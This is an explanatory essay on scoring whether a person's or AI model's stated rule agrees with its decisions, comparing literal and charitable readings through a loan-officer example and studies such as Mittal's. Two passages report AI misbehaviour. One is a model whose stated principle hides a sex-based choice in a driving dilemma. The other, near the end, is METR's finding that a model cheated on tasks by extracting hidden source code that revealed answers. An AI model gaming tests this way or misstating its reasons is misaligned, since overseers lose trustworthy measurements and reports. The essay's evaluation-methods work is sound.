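# Literal and charitable readings of stated rules, and the bias of coders who have seen the behaviour

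## What is scored when behaviour is compared with a stated rule

Some experiments ask a person or an AI model to state the rule by which they decide a certain kind of question, and then check whether their decisions agree with it. The results are evidence about how well people know their own minds and, for language models (AI systems that produce text on request), about whether a model's account of what it will do is reliable. A *stated rule* is a rule for one's own decisions, given in free text by the person or model being tested. A *case* is one item on which that person or model had to decide, such as a loan application, an image or a request.

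Sometimes one can simply count how many decisions agree with a stated rule. But a rule written in free text seldom settles every case, so someone must first decide what the words require, and two sensible people may decide differently.

### The experiment in order

The experimenter first elicits the rule. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, elicited rules from four language models from 2024 and 2025 for 45 categories of sensitive request, including surveillance and copyright infringement. For each category, the model answered five questions: what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, whether the phrasing of a request matters, and what its policy is in one sentence. Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, elicited a much narrower rule. They asked 173 people, and five models that take images as well as text, what share of an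 object's pixels must be a given colour for the object to count as that colour. The people answered on a slider from 0 to 100.

Each study then presents a set of cases. Mittal sent each model several standard collections of test requests, with every request in a fresh conversation so that the model could not see its own stated rule. Nemitz and colleagues had each person judge 90 line drawings of objects and shapes, with anywhere from none to all of the area coloured in.

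Responses were easy to record in the colour experiment because people pressed a button for white, for the colour in the picture or, as a check on careless answers, for a colour that did not appear in it. Mittal's models replied in prose, so a program used 48 typical refusal phrases to help sort the replies into refusals, compliance and partial compliance, and passed the doubtful ones to another language model.

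The fourth step is to interpret the rule. Nemitz and colleagues had little to interpret. If someone states a threshold of X percent and the drawing is Y percent coloured, the rule requires the colour word when Y is at least X and "white" when Y is less. Mittal had a language model sort each policy into one of four types (refusal without exceptions, refusal with conditions, refusal that depends on conditions and on phrasing, and policies too vague to test) and fixed in advance which response each testable type predicts for each kind of request. The last step, comparing predictions with responses, is then mechanical.

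Nemitz and colleagues asked some people the threshold question before the drawings and others after them. The average answer was 60 percent in the first group and 52 percent in the second, so the timing of the question can change the rule people state, regardless of how that rule is then read.

### Readings and the score

Suppose someone asks a loan officer how she decides, and she writes, "I turn down applicants with a history of late payments." She then marks each application in a stack "turn down" or "approve".

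A *reading* is an interpretation of a stated rule that says, for each case, which response the rule requires or that it requires none. Where there are two possible responses, a reading is a function of the rule's text and the case:

$$R(\text{rule}, \text{case}) \in \{\text{respond A},\ \text{respond B},\ \text{no prediction}\}$$

For the loan officer, A is "turn down" and B is "approve". A *scoreable case* is one for which the rule, as read, requires a definite response. The *faithfulness score* is the share of scoreable cases in which the behaviour matches:

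$$\text{score}(R) = \frac{\text{number of scoreable cases where the response is the one } R \text{ requires}}{\text{number of scoreable cases}}$$

The reading R determines which responses count as matches (the numerator) and how many cases are counted (the denominator). If R makes no prediction for any case, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

Mittal's score has a direct precedent in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which studies explanations that models give for single answers. If a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer yes for penguins too. Chen and colleagues describe the reader's expectation as a function from questions to answers, with an extra value for questions on which the reader can infer nothing. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the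 model gives the answer the reader expected. Mittal's score is calculated the same way within each category and then averaged across categories.

A score of this kind should be reported with the share of cases it covers. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, test written principles that are meant to explain which of two texts people preferred. Each principle yields a vote for A, a vote for B or "not applicable" on each pair. They report *coverage*, the share of pairs on which the principle yields a vote, separately from *accuracy*, the share of those votes that agree with the recorded preference. Mittal's results show why both are useful. The reasoning model o4-mini had the best score by far, 0.80, but it had no testable rule in 13 of the 45 categories. Multiplying the score by the share of categories with a testable rule lowers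 it to 0.57, about level with GPT-4.1, which scored 0.545 with a testable rule in every category. Gaps in coverage are not unique to o4-mini. Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions that an explanation was likely to settle, but on their yes-or-no task human readers could infer an answer for at most 59 percent of the questions.

A high score can also come cheap. If the loan officer turns down nine applicants in ten whatever their records look like, a reading that predicts "turn down" for everybody will score about 0.9. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, deal with this by having a second model, the predictor, guess the first model's answer to a related question twice, once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure is the improvement as a fraction of the room there was for improvement:

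$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

The result ranged from 11 to 37 percent across 18 models. This method accounts for the base rate, but the rule still needs interpreting. The predictor now does that, and nobody records which reading it used.

### What the loan rule leaves open

The officer's sentence is fairly typical. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 learned an invented category from examples, stated its rule at each stage and sorted new objects, so that one could check whether the rule would have produced the sorting. An earlier study had given people the same kind of task and also asked for their rules. Their written answers were generally much less specific than the rule they seemed to be applying, and the earlier researchers did not report or analyse these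 answers.

The officer's phrase could cover a single late payment or require several. On a medical form, one heart attack is enough for "a history of heart attacks", but someone with "a history of missing meetings" has missed several. The phrase also does not specify how late a payment has to be, or how recent, to count. An applicant who paid one instalment three days late six years ago falls under the rule on one reading and outside it on another.

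Readings of a rule can also differ in scope. The officer may mean late payments on loans only, or also on rent and telephone bills, and she may or may not include a co-applicant's. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule to minimise harm, where "harm" can mean physical injury alone or also include damage to feelings and reputations. Scope can determine a whole score. For one of Mittal's models, DeepSeek-V3.1, the stated rule was to refuse every request in the category "religious proselytizing", but when a test request asked for a Facebook post presenting Hinduism as the path to enlightenment, the model wrote one. It did something similar on all ten items and scored zero. One could object that writing a post for a user is not proselytising by the model. The objection is weak, since the model had been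 answering a question about requests of exactly that kind, but it concerns the meaning of the rule, so no amount of data on the model's replies would settle it.

Unstated exceptions are harder to limit. Suppose the bank itself caused the late payment by losing a transfer, or the applicant was in hospital at the time. Most people would say the officer never meant her rule to cover such cases, and did not mention them because nobody lists every exception when answering a simple question. But with enough exceptions, any rule can fit any behaviour. Mayne and colleagues describe a driving dilemma in which GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run straight into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. A reader could save the principle by adding "unless that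 would kill women", but nothing in the explanation suggests this exception, and the only reason to add it is the behaviour the principle was supposed to predict.

If the officer had hedged and written "I usually turn down applicants with a history of late payments", the function above could not have represented "usually" well, because it returns one response per case and "usually" describes many cases. A scorer could ignore the word and predict "turn down" every time, but then an officer who means eight times in ten, and does exactly that, scores 0.8 despite perfect self-knowledge. A scorer could also decline to predict any single case, which leaves nothing to score. Or a scorer could test the rate instead of the cases, but then somebody has to choose what rate "usually" means.

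The last question is whether the sentence requires anything for applicants who have never paid late, and it probably has the largest effect on how many cases can be scored. Logically, the sentence requires nothing for them: "I turn down everyone with late payments" is compatible with turning down everyone else too, perhaps for low income. But someone who asks how the officer decides and gets this answer will assume that a clean record normally means approval. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, discuss the same gap using a classroom policy that students cannot use AI for their homework, and a student who uses AI to quiz herself on the course. The policy neither prohibits nor addresses what she does.

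Dong and colleagues' remedy is to ask each reader two questions, whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. With q = 1 for a yes to the first and q′ = 1 for a yes to the second, the reader's verdict is (q + (1 − q′))/2, which is one half for a reader who answers no to both. Asking both questions would work just as well for stated rules, since a double no identifies the cases with no prediction. Their ambiguity measure fits stated rules less well. For each case it is 4x̄(1 − x̄), where x̄ is the average verdict, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when every reader answers no to both questions. Such a case does no harm to a faithfulness score, because the readers all agree that the rule requires nothing and the case is dropped. The harm comes from cases where half the readers think the rule requires approval and the other half think it requires nothing.

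Chen and colleagues had this problem. A model had said that a monkey would not outlive a human being, and explained this by giving the average lifespan of each. Annotators disagreed about whether the explanation predicted the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" Some thought it did because it showed that the model compares lifespans, while others thought it didn't because it gave no lifespan for turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues then told annotators to judge whether an explanation logically entailed an answer, with common knowledge allowed, and to mark the question as unpredictable if it didn't. Annotators still agreed only moderately on one task and less on the other.

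An experimenter can try to close these gaps when asking for the rule. Mittal asks for the default, conditions and exceptions one by one, and the instructions require concrete, testable criteria. Mittal acknowledges that such questions may push a model towards firmer commitments than it would otherwise have made, so some of the inconsistency may come from the questionnaire.

### What the rule requires and what the behaviour was

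Identifying a mismatch between rule and behaviour depends on deciding what the rule requires in the case and what the person or model did. These two decisions are easy to confuse. Suppose an officer's rule is to turn down applicants with a history of late payments, and she offers 5,000 to an applicant who has five late payments and asked for 20,000. Whether five late payments are a history is a question about her rule. Whether the smaller offer counts as turning the applicant down is a question about her behaviour, at least if the form has a box for "other". If the form has only two boxes, the second question disappears but the first remains.

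Mittal checked the two decisions separately. When a second model, GPT-4o, sorted the 180 policies again, it put 24 into a different type. Treating partial compliance strictly rather than leniently changed scores by at most 0.008. These results show that deciding how to score the behaviour does not settle how to code the rule. They do not prove that rules are generally harder to code than replies, because the figures are in different units and 18 of the 24 changes concerned o4-mini.

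Many studies merge the decisions by asking a judge whether a response complies with a rule. He and colleagues asked five language models to judge compliance with 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the test conversations. This is a lenient measure of disagreement, since one dissenter in five is enough, and a verdict of "complies" or "does not comply" does not show whether the models differed over the rule or over the response. Clifford and colleagues come closer to isolating the rule, because their models only had to say which of two texts a principle favours. When two different models both thought a principle applied, they voted the same way 73 percent of the time. A single model agreed with itself about 81 percent of the time, so much, but not all, of the disagreement is noise.

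The clearest illustration comes from traffic law. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on a University of Oxford blog, recounts an experiment in which 52 programmers had to automate the enforcement of speed limits, using the speeds that a sensor had logged in a car over an hour-long commute. The programmers did not have to judge how fast the car was going, but they had to decide whether a long run of readings above the limit was one offence or one for every reading. The people who wrote the law had police officers in mind and never needed to specify this. Legally trained participants also met problems of interpretation when they turned provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into computer code, although checks on the coding made their versions much more alike (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2024).

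Even a numerical rule needs interpretation. A person who tells Nemitz and colleagues that an apple counts as red if at least 50 percent of it is red may mean half of the pixels as a computer counts them, or half of the apple as it looks to her, and people tend to overestimate how much of a picture a colour covers. Which button she pressed is clear on either reading. The loan officer's ticks in the two boxes are likewise a complete record of what she decided, but they show what she meant by "history" only if one assumes that she followed her rule, which is what is being tested. A coder who has seen the ticks may make that assumption without noticing.

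## Choosing between a literal and a charitable reading

A *literal reading* takes the words of a stated rule in their ordinary sense and adds no unstated exceptions. A *charitable reading* gives the rule the most sensible meaning its author could have intended, and the reader chooses that meaning without looking at the behaviour under test. Courts face the same choice. Under Irish law, an applicant for citizenship needs a year's "continuous residence" in Ireland immediately before applying. In 2019, the High Court consulted a dictionary and decided that "continuous" meant unbroken, so even a day trip abroad would disqualify an applicant (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, 2023). The Court of Appeal called this overly literal and allowed up to six weeks of foreign travel.

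The loan officer's rule was "I turn down applicants with a history of late payments." A literal reader who takes "a history" to mean two or more late payments will predict "turn down" for anyone with that many, on any kind of bill, however long ago and for whatever reason. Read literally, the rule requires no particular decision about anyone else.

A charitable reader starts from the purpose of such a rule. A bank wants to know whether the applicant will repay, so the reader might count only late loan payments from the last five years that were the applicant's fault. The reader will also take the rule to imply that applicants with a clean record are normally approved.

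| Applicant's record | Literal reading | Charitable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Six loan payments late, the last of them this spring | turn down | turn down |
| Two loan payments late because the bank lost the transfers | turn down | approve |
| Two telephone bills paid late nine years ago | turn down | approve |
| One loan payment late last year | no prediction | approve |
| Nothing ever paid late | no prediction | approve |

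An officer who turned down only the first of these applicants would score one out of three on the literal reading and five out of five on the charitable one. An officer who turned down all five would score three out of three and one out of five, respectively. A charitable reading is therefore not the same as a lenient one, because it adds commitments that the speaker can break as well as exceptions that excuse her.

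The literal reader also makes a choice in deciding that a history takes at least two late payments. Evidence about usage could support that choice, though researchers disagree about where to look for it. In *Ordinary Meaning and Consilience of Evidence*, Sytsma describes some legal researchers moving from collections of texts towards questionnaires while some philosophers move the other way. *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* describes a kind of questionnaire that would suit stated rules. Participants saw two objects at a time and chose the better example of a vehicle, and researchers can rank the objects from many such choices. The same method, applied to pairs of payment records, would show which records people regard as doubtful examples of a history.

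In the terms of content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, a literal reader works with *manifest content* and a charitable reader with *latent content*. White and Marsh (2006), in *Content Analysis*, describe manifest content as the recurring, easily identifiable aspects of a text. Latent content is what a coder has to infer, either by recognising a pattern in the text's cues or by drawing on their own ideas to supply the meaning. Whether the officer's rule mentions late payments is manifest, but what she would do about a lost transfer is latent. She wrote nothing about lost transfers, so the coder has to rely on their own idea of what a reasonable lender would want. When content analysts first tried to go beyond explicit content in the 1930s and 1940s, agreement between coders was poor, and a charitable reader of stated rules should expect the same problem.

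### Two things that "charity" can mean

Charity can mean choosing what the speaker most plausibly meant. The evidence for what she meant is the wording of the rule, the question she was answering, other things she has said and common knowledge about lending. All of it is available before anyone opens the applications, so the reader can write down an interpretation first and not change it afterwards.

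Charity can also mean choosing whatever makes the speaker consistent. Suppose the officer approved someone with three late payments, all on a credit card. A reader who wants her to come out consistent will conclude that she only meant instalment loans. If she then approved someone who was late on a car loan, the reader will conclude that she meant mortgages. This reader needs the decisions in order to arrive at the reading. With R for a reading, as before, the method is to choose

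$$R^{*} = \underset{R \in \mathcal{R}}{\arg\max}\ \text{score}(R)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of readings the reader is willing to consider. With ten applicants and two possible responses there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of decisions. If $\mathcal{R}$ has no limits, it contains a perfect match for each of them, and the best score is always 1, even for an officer who tossed a coin.

In a charitable reading, by definition, the reader looks only for what the speaker plausibly meant, and may do so by checking for consistency with her other statements. If the officer once wrote in a staff handbook that a single slip is not a history, the reader can rely on the handbook, because it is not part of the behaviour under test.

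### How people read rules when nobody tells them how

In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued in the *Harvard Law Review* about a rule forbidding vehicles in a park. Hart thought the words were enough to exclude an ordinary car. Fuller asked about a working army truck that some citizens wanted to put on a pedestal as a war memorial. He thought the rule obviously allowed the truck, and that one could only see this by considering its purpose.

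Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, studied this dispute in a series of experiments. In one, 200 volunteers read about four rules, such as a ban on shoes in a house whose owner wants clean floors. Each person saw one case that broke both the text and the purpose of a rule (dirty boots), one that broke neither (clean bare feet), one that broke only the text (brand new shoes) and one that broke only the purpose (muddy bare feet). They judged the rule broken 93 percent of the time when the case broke both, 4 percent when it broke neither, 62 percent when it broke only the text and 22 percent when it broke only the purpose. Participants with legal training gave similar answers in the last two cases, at 58 and 25 percent.

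Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models*, repeated the comparison with 119 people, who each judged 96 cases under eight rules, with a few seconds per case. Participants saw a violation in 65 percent of cases that breached only the text and 26 percent of cases that breached only the purpose. They typically took 2.7 to 3 seconds to judge these cases, compared with 2.3 seconds when text and purpose agreed. Results were similar when the researchers asked another 124 people whether the person had complied with the rule, instead of whether they had violated it.

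An experimenter who gives coders a rule without saying how to read it should therefore expect some to read it literally and others charitably. In another of Struchiner and colleagues' studies, participants considered a restaurant that had banned dogs after one annoyed the customers, and 48 percent thought a guide dog broke the rule. A faithfulness score based on such judgements would depend on which coders the experimenter recruited.

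The mixture also depends on what else the coders have to answer. In their last study, with 364 people, Struchiner and colleagues varied whether participants also judged if the person in the story was morally to blame. Without that question, participants agreed about equally that the rule had been broken when the person violated only its text (3.46 on a seven-point scale) and when the person violated only its purpose (3.54). With it, the rating for violations of the text rose to 4.58, while the rating for violations of the purpose barely changed (3.45). The results fit two explanations. People who have given their moral opinion may assume that the other question must be about something else. Or they may think of rules as purely textual all along, but only manage to apply that idea once they can express their disapproval separately. In either case, a coding form with a separate question about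 whether a decision was reasonable will probably produce more literal readings.

Flanagan and colleagues' experiments raise a more serious problem for charitable coders. They gave 127 law students in Ireland rules with either a good or a bad purpose. For example, a speed limit of 30 km/h existed either to make the roads safer or because a king enjoyed tormenting his subjects. When the purpose was good, students agreed more strongly that someone had broken the rule if the person's act defeated that purpose, by about two points on a seven-point scale. When the purpose was bad, the difference was 0.35 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The students seem to have judged partly by what they themselves thought right, since the bad purposes should also have counted if they were judging only by what the rule-maker wanted.

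A charitable reading can bring in the coder's own moral views. A coder who thinks banks are too hard on poor customers may give a loan officer's rule humane exceptions that never occurred to the officer. Fuller would have accepted this, because he saw finding a rule's purpose as a moral exercise and not an inquiry into anyone's intentions, but it is a problem for a researcher who wants to know what the officer meant. In Flanagan and colleagues' later experiments, people departed from the text more often under time pressure and less often when they had to wait before answering, so tired coders hurrying through a long list may be especially prone to adding such exceptions.

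Language models may read rules in a similar way to people. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) cites earlier work that ran several of these text-and-purpose studies on models and found that their judgements correlated very highly with people's.

All these participants judged rules that someone had made for other people, usually with the purpose stated, whereas the officer was describing her own decisions and gave no purpose. The experiments are therefore a guide to how untrained coders are likely to read her rule, but they don't show which reading the experimenter should ask for.

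### The case for the literal reading

One argument for the literal reading is that it makes scores easier to reproduce. A score is not much use unless another team, given the same rules and the same decisions, would get roughly the same number, and readers agree more easily about what words mean than about what a speaker would sensibly have wanted.

Decent evidence supports the second premise. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports an international group's studies, which had 5,794 participants in all. Across 15 countries, people relied more on a rule's letter than on its spirit, although the size of the difference varied a good deal. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) gives an example from the survey, a law that punishes drivers if a breathalyser detects any trace of alcohol. A driver who has used mouthwash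 violates only the law's text, and one who has taken ecstasy violates only its purpose. In a further experiment, people became more literal when they had an incentive to give the same answer as a partner they could not communicate with, apparently because they expected the text to be the easiest thing to agree on.

Agreement about the text is far from complete, though. *Traditional and Computational Canons* reports an experiment in which 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people interpreted the words at issue in 180 legal disputes. In each dispute, a judge had claimed to follow the plain meaning by relying on one maxim of interpretation over another. About three-quarters of participants tended to favour the same interpretation in a given case, and the court had chosen that interpretation in four cases out of five. Three-quarters is respectable for disputes that had reached a court and could be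 argued either way. The argument is also weaker than it seems, because although two teams may well write different charitable readings, either reading, once written down, can be applied as mechanically as a literal one.

A second argument for the literal reading is that a stated rule is a commitment. Other people act on what a speaker tells them: someone with two late payments may not bother to apply for the loan, and a company may put a model in front of customers because of what the model has said it will refuse. Because these people have only the speaker's words to go on, the speaker should be answerable for those words. Struchiner and colleagues describe a legal version of this argument, in which people who disagree about what is right can still plan their lives around a rule if everyone reads it by its text. The premises seem correct, but people rely on what they take a speaker to mean,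 so the argument supports the reading an ordinary audience would give rather than a strictly literal one. That reading usually stays close to the words but includes whatever they obviously imply. For example, an applicant with a clean record will expect approval, even though the officer's rule, read literally, does not guarantee it.

The last argument is that a charitable reading can reward vague speakers. Suppose another officer writes, "I look at the whole picture." A charitable reader has to fill in nearly all the content and will naturally choose a sensible lending policy. If the officer is sensible too, she will score well despite having told the reader almost nothing. A literal reader would not fill in the policy for her. But a speaker can still do well on the few predictions that a vague rule makes, as o4-mini did in Mittal's tests, so a literal reading removes her advantage only if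 the experimenter reports coverage beside the score.

### The case for the charitable reading

In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people regularly mean more than they literally say. He proposed that a hearer assumes the speaker is cooperating, which involves being truthful, relevant, clear and brief, and giving as much information as the conversation needs and no more. When the literal words would fall short of this, the hearer works out what else the speaker must have meant. Grice called this extra meaning a *conversational implicature*. If a motorist says he has run out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner, the motorist can infer that the garage is probably open, since the reply would otherwise be pointless.

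Grice's account explains both things a charitable reader adds to the loan rule. A cooperative speaker who often turned people down for other reasons would have said so, so the officer's silence on that point implies that she approves people with a clean record. But a cooperative speaker also avoids giving more detail than the question calls for, so her silence about lost transfers and hospital stays is not evidence that she makes no exceptions.

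The main argument for a charitable reading is that speakers leave out what a hearer can be expected to supply, including when they state a rule in answer to an open question. A score that treats every omission as a denial will therefore partly measure how much the speaker wrote. If two officers would decide any given application the same way, but one describes her practice in a sentence and the other fills a page with exceptions, a literal reading will usually give the first a lower score. Some language models write much more than others, so an experimenter who reads their rules literally could mistake a difference in length for a difference in self-knowledge.

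One can object that the officer who filled a page has shown foresight that the other has not. The officer who wrote less may have had the hospital exception in mind all along or thought of it only when she saw a patient's file, and under a charitable reading she gets credit for it either way.

The strength of the objection depends on what the speaker was asked. Mittal used a questionnaire to ask models directly when they refuse and when they comply. If a speaker is explicitly invited to list exceptions and lists none, it is reasonable to conclude that she had no important ones in mind. A charitable reader should therefore add fewer exceptions the more the experimenter has asked about them.

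Grice's theory also limits what a charitable reading can add to a stated rule. A hearer must be able to work out an implicature from the words, the context and the assumption that the speaker is cooperating, so a coder can't use the speaker's later behaviour to establish one. A speaker can also cancel an implicature without contradicting herself, as the officer would by adding "but I turn down plenty of other people as well". So when a score depends heavily on an implied commitment, the experimenter can ask about it before the test begins.

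The choice of reading should depend on what the score is for. If the aim is to find out whether people know how they decide, and they have answered an open question in a sentence or two, a charitable reading is fairer because the score should reflect what they had in mind. A literal reading is better for checking a carefully drafted published policy, or for rules from a questionnaire that asked for exceptions. It is also safer when many coders work separately. If users will rely on a model's description of itself, the experimenter could ask a sample of users what they would expect in each case. If the score has more than one purpose, it makes sense to report a score under each reading.

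### Is behaviour evidence of meaning?

The best-known version of the principle of charity in philosophy appears to forbid exactly what the definition of a charitable reading requires. W. V. Quine took the phrase "principle of charity" from Neil Wilson and used it in *Word and Object* (1960). Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language, whose only evidence is what people say and the circumstances in which they say it. If the translation has speakers sincerely asserting obvious contradictions, Quine thought the linguist should suspect the translation, because the speakers are less likely to be that silly than the translator is to be wrong.

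Donald Davidson gave the principle a much larger role. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973) he pointed out that an interpreter who knew a speaker's beliefs could work out what her sentences mean from the circumstances in which she accepts them, and one who knew the meanings could work out her beliefs. The interpreter starts out knowing neither, so Davidson proposed assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and right about the world, and looking for meanings that make her so.

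Donald Davidson's "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) gives an example involving ketches and yawls, two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. You see a ketch sail by, and your friend, who has good eyesight and a clear view, calls it a handsome yawl. He may have made a mistake about the mast, but he more likely uses the word "yawl" a little differently from you.

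If Davidson is right, the officer's decisions are evidence of what she means by "a history". If she approves every applicant with exactly one late payment, we would naturally conclude that she doesn't count one late payment as a history. A coder who refuses to look at her decisions would then be ignoring relevant evidence. This is hard to deny as a point about meaning in general.

But this does not mean that the coder should look at the officer's behaviour. In the boat example, you could work out what your friend meant by his word because you had independent reasons to trust his eyesight. Nobody has such reasons to trust the officer's knowledge of how she decides, since that knowledge is what is being tested. If the coder assumes she has it, the score will confirm the assumption.

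Davidson's principle also applies to a person's language as a whole. He thought that some errors remain even under a charitable reading, and that broad agreement makes it possible to identify them. An officer who is wrong about one of her habits can still be understood. Davidson argued in "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970) that people can act against their own better judgement, so he is unlikely to have wanted interpreters to explain away every such lapse.

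One can also follow Davidson's advice without using the decisions under test. The officer has probably used the word "history" in other letters and memos. Her earlier loan decisions are evidence too, but if they are used, the score partly measures whether she keeps deciding as she did before. It is then a weaker measure of whether anyone could have predicted her decisions from her statement alone.

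### Can any conduct be made to fit?

In section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein stated the paradox that a rule could not determine any course of action, because every course of action can be made to agree with the rule under a suitable interpretation. But then every course of action can also be made to conflict with the rule, and talk of agreement and conflict loses its meaning. A reader who can choose any reading at all, and picks the one that gives the highest score, is in this position.

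Saul Kripke made the problem vivid in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

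You should have answered 5 on that interpretation, which fits every sum you have ever done as well as addition does. Saying that you were following a procedure such as counting doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. Similarly, if the loan officer turned down late payers until June and approved them from then on, a determined reader could claim that her rule only ever concerned payments missed before June.

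One response is that the answers you are disposed to give settle what you mean by "plus". Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If dispositions settled the meaning, a person who regularly forgets to carry would be correctly following some other rule, and nobody could ever be wrong. The same objection applies to faithfulness scores. If a reader derives the officer's rule from her behaviour, her lapses become part of the rule and the test cannot detect them.

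Wittgenstein goes on to say in the same section that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what people call following the rule or going against it in practice. Kripke took this to mean that other people compare your answers with the ones they would give, though many commentators reject that as an account of Wittgenstein's view. It at least suggests a workable standard for an experimenter, which is that the officer's words require what competent speakers would say they require if told the rule and the case.

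A more direct reply to the paradox is that most of these readings are absurd, and that it is enough to require a reading to be general, simple and tied to the text. Each condition rules out some readings. A general reading may not name individual applicants, which excludes "except Mr Byrne". But generality alone rules out little, because "except left-handed applicants born on 4 March" is general in form and may still describe only one person.

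Preferring simple readings rules out the one about left-handed applicants. Philosophers have doubted how far simplicity can be relied on, because what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain time if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Someone whose basic colour words were like "grue" would find "green" complicated. Kripke added that simplicity might help us choose between two hypotheses about what a person meant, but it does not explain what would make either of them true. These are difficulties for a theory of meaning, but an experimenter can avoid most of them by requiring readings to be short when written in ordinary English.

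If a reading must be tied to the text, every condition it adds must spell out some word of the rule. This excludes the exception for women that would have saved GPT-5.2's principle in the driving dilemma. Unfortunately, it also excludes the exception for the hospital patient, because no word in the officer's rule refers to illness. A charitable reader needs a slightly looser test and can take one from Grice, allowing an exception if a hearer who knew only the rule and its context would have supplied it.

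Many readings of the loan rule meet all three conditions. "A history" could mean at least one, two or three late payments, and "late" could mean late by a day or by a month. The relevant period could be two years, five years or a lifetime, and the payments could be on loans only or on any bill. That gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 readings, all general, short and tied to a word the officer used. If she decided by tossing a coin, her decisions would on average agree with any one reading chosen beforehand in about half of the scoreable cases. A reader who saw her decisions first and then picked whichever of the 36 matched them most often could usually report a higher rate of agreement.

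## How much the choice of reading changes the score

In this made-up example, the loan officer with the rule "I turn down applicants with a history of late payments" has decided on 20 applications. All the late payments were recent, on loans, and the applicant's own fault, so the only doubts are how many late payments make a history and what the rule requires for applicants without one.

| Late payments | Applicants | Turned down | Approved |
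|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| One | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Three or more | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The rule has four possible readings because a coder makes two choices. The first is whether any late payment counts as a history or only a repeated pattern does. The second is whether the rule implies approval for everyone it does not turn down or requires nothing for them.

| What counts as a history | Everyone else | Matches | Score |
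|---|---|---|---|
| Any late payment | approve | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Repeated late payments | approve | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Any late payment | no prediction | 7 of 12 | 58% |
| Repeated late payments | no prediction | 6 of 6 | 100% |

The same decisions score anywhere from 58 to 100 percent depending on how the rule is read, and a sensible coder could defend each reading. A coder who reads the rule literally, counts two or more late payments as a history, and makes no prediction for anyone else arrives at 100 percent. A charitable coder who also expects approval for everyone else arrives at 90, because the officer turned down two people with at most one late payment.

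### Which cases move

If the rule implies approval for everyone else, the two definitions of a history disagree only about the six applicants with one late payment. The officer approved five of them and rejected one. Switching from "any late payment" to "repeated late payments" therefore adds five matches and removes one, a net gain of four cases, or 20 points.

For two readings that each predict one of two responses in every case, the difference is

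$$\text{score}(R_2) - \text{score}(R_1) = d\,(1 - 2m)$$

where d is the share of cases on which the readings disagree, and m is the share of those cases in which the behaviour matches R₁. Here d is 6/20 and m is 1/6, so the difference is 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2. The experimenter can work out d from the rule and the cases alone, before anyone looks at the decisions, and the score cannot move by more than d.

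Leaving out unclear cases can raise a score as much as reading the rule generously, though the coder who does it probably feels cautious. Suppose a coder starts from the reading that gave 70 percent, then decides that a single late payment is too unclear to score. Without those six applicants, the officer matches the rule in 13 of 14 cases, or 93 percent. The generous reading gave only 90 percent, because it still counted the applicant she turned down over one late payment as a mismatch.

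Dropping cases does not always help, though. If c is the coverage that remains, then

$$s_{\text{kept}} - s_{\text{all}} = (1 - c)\,(s_{\text{kept}} - s_{\text{dropped}})$$

so the score rises only if the behaviour matches the rule less often in the dropped cases than in the others. When any late payment counts as a history, leaving out the eight applicants with clean records lowers the score from 70 to 58 percent, because the officer had approved seven of them, as the rule implied.

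The perfect score in the table is also based on only six applicants. An officer who breaks her rule one time in ten would still have a 53 percent chance (0.9⁶) of following it with all six.

### Dropped cases in real tests

METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In some runs the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR did not consider any of the three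 figures robust.

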